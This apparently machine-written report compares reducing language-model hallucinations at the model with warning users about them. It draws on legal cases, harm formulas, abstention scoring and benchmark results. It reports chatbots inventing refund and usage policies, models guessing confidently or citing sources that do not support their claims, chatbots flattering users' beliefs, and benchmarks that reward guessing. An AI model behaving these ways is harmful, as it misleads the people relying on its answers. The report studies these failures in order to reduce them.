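# Reducing AI hallucinations in the model or warning the user: which protects people better

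## Two places to stop a false answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent tone as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. Developers and the companies that deploy the models can protect people in two ways. They can change the system so that fewer false statements reach anyone, or they can leave the answers alone and try to change how people treat them, for example with a notice under the chat window or a link to a source. The two approaches act at different points between a false answer and the harm it does, as a dispute over an airline ticket shows.

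On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that even customers who had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not in fact accept requests after travel, and the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said so. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and a representative said each flight would cost about C$380 with the discount; there is no evidence that the representative mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a little over C$1,600, applied for the refund within a week, and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 a representative conceded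 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a remedy.

The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. It put the loss at C$650.88 and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

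Air Canada never explained what kind of software its chatbot was, so it may not have been a language model. There is less doubt about a later case at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its support bot invented a policy on using the product on several machines, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that co-founder Michael Truell attributed this to "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". The type of software makes little difference to the customer, since in both cases the company's own channel supplied a plausible rule that did not exist.

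### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination here means a plausible output that is false or that the relevant source does not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of a false fact in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai was born in the autumn.

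A German judgment, LG München I (2026), gives an example of an unsupported claim. Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear with its search results. For searches that paired a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the overview connected two Munich publishing companies to dubious firms. The court found that none of the linked pages made that connection, and that the article listed as the first source did not mention the publishers.

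Researchers often separate these as failures of factuality and faithfulness, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out the distinction. The Munich overview failed on both counts, but an answer can also be true and lack support. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that 91% of the overviews' answers were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers. Readers could not have confirmed those answers by following the links.

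### From output to decision

A false answer leads to a loss through several steps. A system produces the answer, an interface shows it, and the user may doubt it, check it and finally act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on people who use AI to get something done, distinguishes the last three steps, which are easy to confuse. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source. Reliance is letting the answer affect one's decision.

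A user who doubts an answer may still not check it, because checking takes time they wanted to spend on something else, such as booking a flight. They can act on the answer anyway, or discard it without looking anything up. Discarding it is safe if the answer is false but wasteful if it is true.

Checking an answer does not always catch the error, so Blanchard and colleagues split verification into attempted and successful. Moffatt, for example, telephoned a person who could have corrected the rule, but asked about the price. Many checks are weaker than that. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 replies from real users to checkable chatbot answers. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. A typical check was a question like "Are you sure?", put to the same system that had made the claim.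 The logs do not record whether anyone opened a source or whether the users who objected were right, so the figure measures visible scrutiny, and the number of errors caught is unknown.

Few experiments measure all these links. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study they reviewed measured reliance, while scepticism and verification mostly went unmeasured. When a warning fails in such a study, researchers often cannot tell whether people ignored it, believed it but did not check, or checked and missed the mistake.

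Appropriate reliance means following a system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Overreliance is following wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones.

Model-side correction is any measure that changes the system's output so that fewer false statements reach the user. A user-side warning leaves the answer's content unchanged and tries to change how the user treats it. The main measures act at the following points between the model and the user.

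| Measure | Side | Link it acts on | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: the system looks up documents before it answers | Model | Production | Fewer false answers |
| Training to abstain: the model learns to decline, for example with "I don't know" | Model | Production | No answer in place of a false one |
| Automatic checking: software tests a draft answer and blocks or revises it | Model | Between production and display | Fewer false answers on the screen |
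| General warning: a fixed notice that the system can be wrong, the same for every answer | User | Doubt | More scepticism overall |
| Answer-specific cue: a highlighted phrase, a stated doubt or a source link for one answer or part of it | User | Doubt and checking | Scepticism in the right place, cheaper verification |
| Forced pause: the interface makes the user stop and think before accepting an answer | User | Checking and action | Less automatic acceptance |

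The great advantage of model-side corrections is that they require no action from the user. A general warning helps only if the user notices it, applies it to the answer at hand, finds a source, reads it correctly and changes what they do. But errors that remain after model-side correction look as plausible as ever, and users may be less watchful. The drop in checking that occurs because a system is usually right is called complacency. If it is strong enough, it could reduce the gain from a better model.

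The two approaches also overlap in practice. Retrieval is meant to improve the answer, but it also provides links, which give the user a cue specific to that answer. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a link to the page that contradicted it, and he still lost money.

### When the model expresses doubt

An answer like "Possibly 3 July, but I am not sure" falls between the two approaches, because the developer has changed the output but the change helps only if the reader heeds the doubt. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, present stated doubt as a third option between answering and abstention (declining to answer). They want the doubt to reflect the model's internal state, so that "I am uncertain" means the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Kalai's three birthdays are an obvious candidate for this kind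 of stated doubt.

A model that hedges every answer doesn't show its user which ones to check, even if its hedges are accurate on average. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% of them right. Its calibration is perfect, because its stated confidence matches its share of correct answers, but the user can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Some errors also come with no internal doubt to report. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and see no remedy except giving the model more knowledge. A chatbot that had learned a wrong refund rule would presumably make this kind of mistake.

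Researchers disagree about whether a false answer counts as a hallucination when the model expresses doubt about it. Yona and colleagues reserve the word for confident errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) do the same in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, arguing that a confident falsehood is more dangerous because it gives the reader no reason to check. The field has mostly not made this distinction. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so.

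The strict definition makes sense for studying models, but it is awkward for comparing ways to protect people. A developer could lower the hallucination rate by attaching doubts to false answers, even if users kept acting on those answers. This report therefore counts a false answer with a doubt attached as a hallucination, and the doubt as an answer-specific cue. If the model withholds the content altogether, that is abstention, which belongs with the model-side corrections.

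### What "protects better" means

One approach protects people better than another if it leads to fewer harmful decisions, after accounting for the good answers lost. If those losses didn't count, the best protection would be a model that never answered, or a warning so alarming that nobody used the product.

A model may abstain on questions it would have got right, and a warned user may discard correct advice. Yona and colleagues call the loss of correct answers through abstention a "utility tax". In their simulation, a well-calibrated model got 25% of its answers wrong, and cutting that to 5% through abstention meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. Per hundred questions, the model withheld 39 correct answers to remove about 20 wrong ones.

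Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the 20 the user would have acted on, how much harm a mistake would do, and how easily the user could find the missing 39 elsewhere. Someone looking up a drug dose might well accept it, while someone settling a pub argument probably wouldn't. The user's effort also matters, because a forced pause slows people down on every answer, including the correct ones.

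Even counting decisions can mislead. A user who accepts everything makes no mistakes as long as the system makes none, so *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats high reliance with little verification as a possible sign of overreliance, even when the usual measures look fine. In health, decisions may be hard to count at all. People who ask an AI about their symptoms often cannot verify the reply, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes that researchers struggle to define and score appropriate reliance in this area.

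Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests given to models, measure only the model's answers, and they can rank models misleadingly. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that are identical except that one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other guesses. The guesser scores higher on a test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A better scoring rule would fix that, but the score still wouldn't measure what users do with the answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models on their own identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. A conversation can go wrong in many ways besides a false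 answer, so the gap does not measure hallucination, but it does show that users' decisions can't be inferred from a model's score.

Surveys of trust have a different weakness, which is that they measure an attitude rather than how people actually rely on a system. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat for information on subjects such as elections, legal matters and health. Someone who trusts a chatbot "somewhat" might check every answer or none. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that people may also trust a system because it agrees with them, however well it performs from case to case. Satisfaction is no better a guide. In an experiment on choosing a car that Blanchard and colleagues review, participants enjoyed searching with a language model more even when their decisions were less accurate.

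Experiments that record a choice before and after the advice come closer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered a question, discussed it with an AI assistant for up to five minutes and then answered again, so reliance could be measured by changes of answer. Because the questions had known solutions, the researchers could separate good changes from bad ones. But most of the questions were about physics and probability, and nobody's money or health depended on the outcome.

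## Theory: what each approach should achieve, alone and together

A short formula captures the route from false answers to losses:

expected harm = N × h × r × c

N is the number of answers people use, h is the share of them that are false, r is the chance that a user acts on a false one, and c is the average loss when that happens. A model-side correction lowers h, while a user-side warning is meant to lower r.

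Suppose people use 1,000 answers, 10% of them false, and act on 80% of the false ones. That makes 80 harmful acts. A developer could halve the error rate, add a warning that cuts the share of false answers people act on from 80% to 60%, or do both.

| Situation | False answers | Share acted on | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Error rate halved | 50 | 80% | 40 |
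| Warning added | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Both, if their effects are independent | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Error rate halved, but users act on every answer | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Independent effects multiply, so each measure prevents fewer harmful acts once the other is in place. The warning prevents 20 with the old system but only 10 with the better one. Halving the error rate prevents more harmful acts here only because it is the larger proportional cut. A warning that reduced r to 40% would prevent just as many, though such a warning may not be feasible.

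The formula leaves out the right answers that users lose because of the protection. If L is the number of right answers that users reject or never receive, and g is the value of each, the total loss is N × h × r × c + L × g. Both approaches can raise L. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, abstention removed about two correct answers for every wrong one. If users would have acted on right and wrong answers equally often, abstention was worthwhile only where acting on a wrong answer is at least about twice as harmful as missing a right one.

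### When a better system makes users less careful

The doubtful assumption is that h and r are independent, since r may rise as h falls and people become complacent. But r cannot exceed 100%, so in the example harmful acts could rise from 40 to at most 50, still well below 80. They would return to 80 only if people also used 1.6 times as many answers.

Growth on that scale is quite possible. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for institutions that review other people's submissions, such as patent offices and courts. Undetected errors equal the number of submissions, times the chance of an error in each, times the chance that the reviewer misses it. If volume triples while the error rate halves, undetected errors rise by half. Naito cites research on more than two million preprints, in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%. Extra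 volume also leaves less time to review each item, so a rise in N can raise r.

Blaming a better chatbot for all of this would be odd, because someone who uses 1.6 times as many answers also gets more correct ones. Naito replies that in fields where errors do severe harm, people's tolerance depends on the absolute number of serious failures.

The ceiling on r is less reassuring when users were careful to begin with. Suppose they act on only 30% of false answers. At a 10% error rate, that makes 30 harmful acts per 1,000 answers. If halving the error rate leads them to act on 60% of false answers, there are still 30 harmful acts. If they act on 80%, there are 40, and the more accurate system causes more harm than the old one. Because r cannot exceed 100%, complacency alone can cancel a halving of the error rate only if r starts at 50% or lower.

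Would sensible users really relax that much? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model in which they do. A worker receives a draft from an AI and decides how many minutes to spend checking it. If the draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of not having found it shrinks exponentially as the worker keeps looking. Repairing an error takes R minutes, while missing it costs c minutes later. The worker stops when another minute of checking would cost more than it is expected to save. This happens once the share of drafts with an undetected error has fallen to

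κ / (c − R)

The AI's error rate does not appear in this expression. With Lijo's figures (κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600), the threshold is 0.85%, so about 8.5 errors per thousand drafts get through whether the AI is wrong 10% or 5% of the time. Halving the AI's error rate doubles r from 8.5% to 17%, which exactly cancels the improvement, though the worker saves about three and a half minutes per draft. Fewer errors get through only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the worker stops checking altogether.

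The same reasoning applies to the less careful users in the first example. Someone who rationally lets through 80% of errors at a 10% error rate has a threshold of 8%, perhaps because little is at stake or checking is slow. If the error rate halves to 5%, it is perfectly rational for this person to stop checking, and all 50 errors get through, as they did in what looked like the worst case for complacency.

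Lijo's exact cancellation depends on convenient assumptions, including that a draft has at most one error that matters and that the worker knows the AI's true error rate. Under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the share that gets through changes as the AI improves. The result about misplaced trust is more robust. Whatever the detection curve, people who underestimate the AI's error rate check less and let more errors through. If κ is five minutes and the AI errs often enough that even an overconfident worker checks a little, a worker who trusts it ten times too much loses 33.5 minutes per draft in total, compared with about seven for one who trusts it ten times too little.

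This asymmetry is an argument for warnings that err on the side of caution. But distrustful workers in Lijo's model only waste time, while real users may also throw away correct drafts. Lijo's experiment used an AI as the reviewer. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the AI let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. This is a useful check of the logic, though people may behave differently.

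Another problem arises when the person who checks the AI's work isn't the one harmed by mistakes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The employer's gains and losses from the work differ from the employee's. Small changes in the AI's ability or the employee's skill at checking can then make the employee switch abruptly from one way of working to another. A better AI can lower the quality of some employees' work even though nobody has misjudged anything, while employees who are good at checking benefit. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua has also modelled how human effort can drop as AI improves, and tested the model on recruiters.

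Users may lose skill as well as motivation. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), an account of how people learn from checking, suggests that users can sensibly copy an assistant they have found to be always right, but that such an assistant may teach them less about judging for themselves than one known to make mistakes. If so, r could keep rising long after the error rate stops falling.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues, more capable systems produce more convincing output. In Lijo's model, this means a larger κ. If finding an error took ten minutes instead of five, the threshold would double to 1.7%, and an AI with half the errors could cause twice the harm. A source link that halved the time needed to find errors would roughly halve the number that got through. For users who already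 check, making an answer easier to verify can protect them more than making it more accurate.

### When a warning costs more than it saves

Suppose a general warning lowers reliance on false answers by b and reliance on right answers by a. Among N answers, it prevents N × h × b harmful acts and causes users to reject N × (1 − h) × a right answers. If a harmful act and a lost right answer matter equally, the two effects balance when h × b = (1 − h) × a. Solving for h gives the break-even error rate:

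h* = a / (a + b)

Above this rate the warning helps, and below it the warning does more harm than good.

If the warning in the example lowers reliance on false answers by 20 percentage points and on right answers by only two, it breaks even when 2/22, or about 9%, of answers are false. With 10% of 1,000 answers false, the warning prevents 20 harmful acts and stops users from relying on 18 right answers, a small net gain. At 5%, it prevents ten harmful acts and stops users from relying on 19 right answers. By improving the system and leaving the warning unchanged, the developer has turned the warning from slightly useful to harmful. A blunt warning, which lowers reliance on all answers equally, breaks even only when half of them are false.

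When a harmful act is k times as bad as a lost right answer, the break-even error rate becomes a / (a + k × b). If k is 10, the warning in the example is worthwhile down to an error rate of about 1%, and even the blunt warning is worthwhile down to 9%. Users also weigh the stakes themselves. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), laypeople who judged images of skin marks with an AI's help tended to risk false alarms rather than missed cancers.

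But even when the stakes are high, a warning that makes people discard some right answers becomes a net loss once errors are rare enough, so blunt warnings lose value as systems improve. The exception is a warning that leads people to check an answer instead of discarding it. If the check confirms the answer, they still use it and lose only the time spent checking. An answer-specific cue can do even better if it appears mainly on false answers, because then a is close to zero. A cue that also made people more willing to trust right answers would be worthwhile at any error rate.

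A similar calculation about news reached a similar conclusion. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, simulated people whose news was 5% misinformation, and who accepted 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. Ending all belief in misinformation improved the simulated information environment about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point. The break-even formula puts the figure nearer 1.6 points, but either way a campaign that made people slightly more suspicious of everything could easily backfire. The model gives every item equal weight, which seriously limits comparisons with chatbots. Acerbi and his colleagues doubt that individual falsehoods do enough damage to make up for their rarity, because a true report could do as much good as each falsehood does harm. That argument is harder to make about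 a wrong dose, which a patient may take before seeing any correction.

### Remove, guard, warn

Engineers who design machinery have long faced the same choice between making a product safer and warning its user, and they have settled on an order. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to follow three steps "in the order given". They must first eliminate hazards through design or, if that is impossible, minimise the risks, then add protective measures against the risks that remain, and finally inform users of any risk still left. The regulation replaces a directive with the same sequence, and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

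An older machinery standard from ISO (2003), the international standards body, explains the order on the grounds that safety built into the machine is likely to last, whereas guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. For a chatbot, the equivalent order would be to reduce false answers through training and retrieval, then block those that remain with automatic checks, and only then put a notice under the chat window. The EU's AI Act has a similar order for high-risk systems.

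The American product-liability case *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*, decided by the Texas Supreme Court in 1998, shows how a prominent warning can fail. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this mismatch, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. But Martinez had just taken another 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he thought the sizes matched. Even if he had known the label by heart, he might not have realised that it applied to him. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness, because it doesn't identify the mistake.

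The manufacturer argued that a tyre could not be defective if it carried a clear warning and was safe when used as directed. Comment j of the second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, took that position. The court rejected it in favour of comment l in the newer edition, under which a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a risk must do so, and cannot substitute a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Competitors had been using a stronger design for years. The court still allowed juries to consider warnings as one factor, and American doctrine is not uniform. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article for lawyers, describes an "obvious conflict" between the two comments.

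This rule fits chatbots less neatly than tyres. The Texas court required that a safer design not destroy the product's usefulness, and a tyre with a stronger rim wire still works as a tyre. A language model is useful because it can answer questions nobody prepared it for, but those are also the questions on which it is liable to make things up. A system that declined them all would be safe but would lose what makes it useful.

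There are theoretical reasons to think that some hallucination will always remain. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a common argument that no computable model can match every possible set of correct answers, so a model that takes on open-ended questions will fail on some of them. If it answers those anyway, it hallucinates. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) says that a model asked to go beyond its data can either admit that it cannot answer or claim more than its evidence supports. But its theorem concerns excess confidence and does not prove that the resulting answer must be false.

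*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) examines the trade-off between hallucination and breadth, the share of all valid outputs that a system produces. An algorithm must generate valid strings from an unknown formal language, and both the breadth and the permitted rate of hallucination affect which families of languages it can handle. This abstract task is very different from answering questions about airline policies, but the result gives some support to the worry that making a system more accurate makes it less useful.

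None of this shows that hallucinations must be common. The impossibility proofs typically use a diagonal argument, which constructs a question that a given system must get wrong, and real users may rarely ask such questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) presents the opposing view.

The engineering rule can apply to a hazard that nobody can remove completely, since the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to minimise what they cannot eliminate. Comment l is more lenient, because an adequate warning will normally be enough if no reasonable design would avoid the risk. A developer who relied on a notice alone because hallucination is inevitable would have a poor argument as long as affordable improvements were available. The proofs imply only that the error rate cannot reach zero on every possible question, which does not justify its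 present level.

The rule also assumes that the maker can foresee how people will use the product. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider the intended use and any misuse that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". Ignoring a warning is arguably predictable too, and In Compliance Magazine discusses this problem for products in general. An airline that installs a support chatbot can foresee that customers will ask about refunds and then buy tickets. It is well placed to estimate c and test the answers that matter most.

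The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has a harder job. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that people use these systems for everything from looking up facts to emotional support, and that what counts as a good result changes with the task. The same question about a drug might come from a novelist or a patient, and often only the user knows which. So the user may know more about c than the developer, who has more control over h. This is a good reason to leave the user some part in the decision, but a fixed notice may not be the best way to do so.

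### What the user's own check can add

A user can also catch errors that the system cannot detect, for example by comparing the refund rule a chatbot states with the written policy. Such a check adds less protection the more often it misses the same errors as the system's own safeguards.

Suppose an automatic check catches 80 of 100 false answers, and a user's check would also catch 80%. If the two fail independently, the user finds 16 of the remaining 20 errors, and four get through. If the user misses the same errors as the software, all 20 get through. Most real cases presumably fall in between. Huang and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that once employees detect an error, their chance of redoing the task correctly does not depend on what the AI produced.

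A user who copies an AI's answer adds no independent check. Cao and colleagues observe that when users over-rely on an AI, its ability limits how well the two perform together. The AI in their skin-cancer experiment classified 12 of 15 images correctly, so a participant who always followed it would have scored 80% and missed one of the three cancers. To score higher, a participant had to disagree with the AI on images it had misclassified.

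That is difficult, and the user's judgement can easily make things worse. Cao and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people working with an AI typically did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, so in those cases they would have done better, on average, to follow the AI every time. Checking improves on the AI's answers only if the errors users catch outweigh the right answers they overturn, and this becomes harder as the AI gets better.

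Some checks on a chatbot's answer look independent but may not be. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that chatbots tend to agree with users and reinforce what they already believe. If a customer wrongly expects a refund and the chatbot agrees, comparing the answer with their own judgement will only confirm the error. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is hardly better, since whatever produced the false answer may also produce the reassurance. Another AI could check the answer, but Naito objects that an unreliable checker also needs checking.

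Even a source link is only a partly independent check. It lets the user catch a system that misstates a page or cites it for a claim it doesn't contain. But if the page itself is wrong or out of date, an answer based on it will have the same error, and a careful reader who follows the link will find that the two agree.

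## Tests of models: how far hallucinations can be reduced

### Why models guess

A language model learns in two stages, and Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. It can pick up spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't work it out if the text never mentions it. The 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one.

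To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues borrow an idea from Alan Turing, who estimated how much a sample had missed from the share of items that appeared in it only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true. The result holds for a model whose probabilities roughly match those of the text, as pretraining is meant to ensure. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its probabilities would match those of the text very poorly.

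The second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant and could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the standard tests discourage this. Developers want their models to score well, and when "I don't know" earns nothing, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right is worth making. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, admitting ignorance might score lower than a reply containing a hallucination.

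This argument is based on incentives, and it doesn't show how much bad scoring contributes to today's hallucinations. OpenAI's data on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, are at least consistent with it. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs, but matched it less closely afterwards.

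### Making wrong answers cost something

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model so in the question. The instruction would set a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

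A model should answer only if this expected score is above zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper prints a penalty of two for this threshold, but its formula gives three.) If the model is 80% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.2 points. If it is 70% sure, the expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine at 90%.

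Other researchers had already penalised wrong answers in specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream tests that developers compete on to do the same, and to state the confidence threshold for answering. One model can then score best at every threshold by abstaining more as the threshold rises. If the threshold is not stated, whether a cautious model or a bold one scores best can depend on the hidden penalty.

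Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. It seems more practical for an airline's refund chatbot. Suppose that, compared with giving the right answer, stating a wrong refund rule does ten times as much harm as not answering. If a right answer scores 1 point and no answer scores 0, a wrong rule should score −9, which is ten points below a right answer. With that penalty, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

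Better scoring gives developers a reason to make models abstain, but they still need a way for models to identify which questions to abstain on, and that has proved the harder problem.

### Training a model to abstain

The obvious method is to train the model on examples in which "I don't know" is the right reply. Whether that reply is right depends on which facts the model has learned, and these change during training. Yona and colleagues point out that a fixed set of examples will sometimes teach a model to answer "I don't know" about a fact it has learned, and sometimes to assert one it hasn't.

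Models do seem to recognise questions that have no answer. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked several models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented, and tended to guess when it was real. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess but too little to make it reliable. If so, a developer who tests abstention with made-up names will overestimate how often the model abstains when it doesn't know the answer, because customers mostly ask about things that exist.

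Abstention also fails when a model is confident in a wrong answer. To measure how often this happens, Kim and colleagues put factual questions to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in many different wordings. For 62% of the questions that the models first got wrong, some other wording produced the right answer. Kim and colleagues call these errors semantic illusions. For 36%, no wording produced the right answer or an expression of doubt. They call these errors confabulations. The share of confabulations fell to 4% when an added instruction invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

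That fall is encouraging, but a question stopped counting as a confabulation if a model admitted doubt under even one wording, so the models may still have answered most versions of it confidently. With semantic illusions, the model can produce the right answer, so abstaining protects the user from the error but also loses an answer that rewording the question might have recovered.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers has had mixed effects. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which it increased hallucination or reduced abstention. Fan and colleagues found that with reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models abstained less.

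### Looking things up

Retrieval lets a model look up facts instead of having to remember them all, which nearly solves the problem on easy questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% of answers right on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, about 3% of which are faulty.

HalluHard is meant to be a more difficult test. It starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Except in programming, the model under test must cite a source for every factual claim, and an automatic judge finds the source, reads it and decides whether it supports the claim. The rates below are percentages of claims, except in programming, where they are percentages of whole responses.

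| Area | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

These models date from late 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so their hallucination rates are probably out of date. Web search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. Most of the reduction came from questions on research and medicine, and in two of the eight comparisons the rate rose slightly.

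Search mainly gets rid of invented sources. On the research questions, it reduced the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA for the statement that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although its designers wanted answers that would not change over time. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the models' inability to open PDFs from the links they found, since many papers are available mainly in that format.

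A claim counts as a hallucination here if its source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. The share of Opus's claims that would mislead someone could therefore be a good deal lower than its 30% hallucination rate.

Errors also carry over between turns. In the three areas with citations, the hallucination rate tended to rise during the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first reply reappeared later. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In programming the rate fell, apparently because follow-up questions were narrower ("fix this function") and gave the model less opportunity to invent things.

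Retrieval helps only if it supplies the fact the model lacks. Of the 14 methods Kim and colleagues re-tested, only those that drew on outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, and those corrected only about 20%. These methods also intervened about equally often whatever the type of error, including when the model already had the knowledge and a different prompt would have been enough.

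### Comparing several answers

A developer can ask a model the same question several times to check for uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. The answers should stay the same if the model has learned the fact and differ if it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

Simply comparing the words won't do, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, gets round this by comparing meanings. Software first groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. It then estimates the probability of each group, p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculates

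entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If all the answers mean the same thing, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is zero. Kalai's three birthdays form three groups with a probability of one third each, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. If two of the three dates had agreed, the entropy would have been about 0.64. A developer picks a cut-off, and when the entropy is above it, the system abstains, looks something up or shows the user a cue.

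The usual measure of how well such a signal works is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. Yona and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks. That is useful, but it means the signal ranks the right answer as more doubtful in about a fifth of such pairs.

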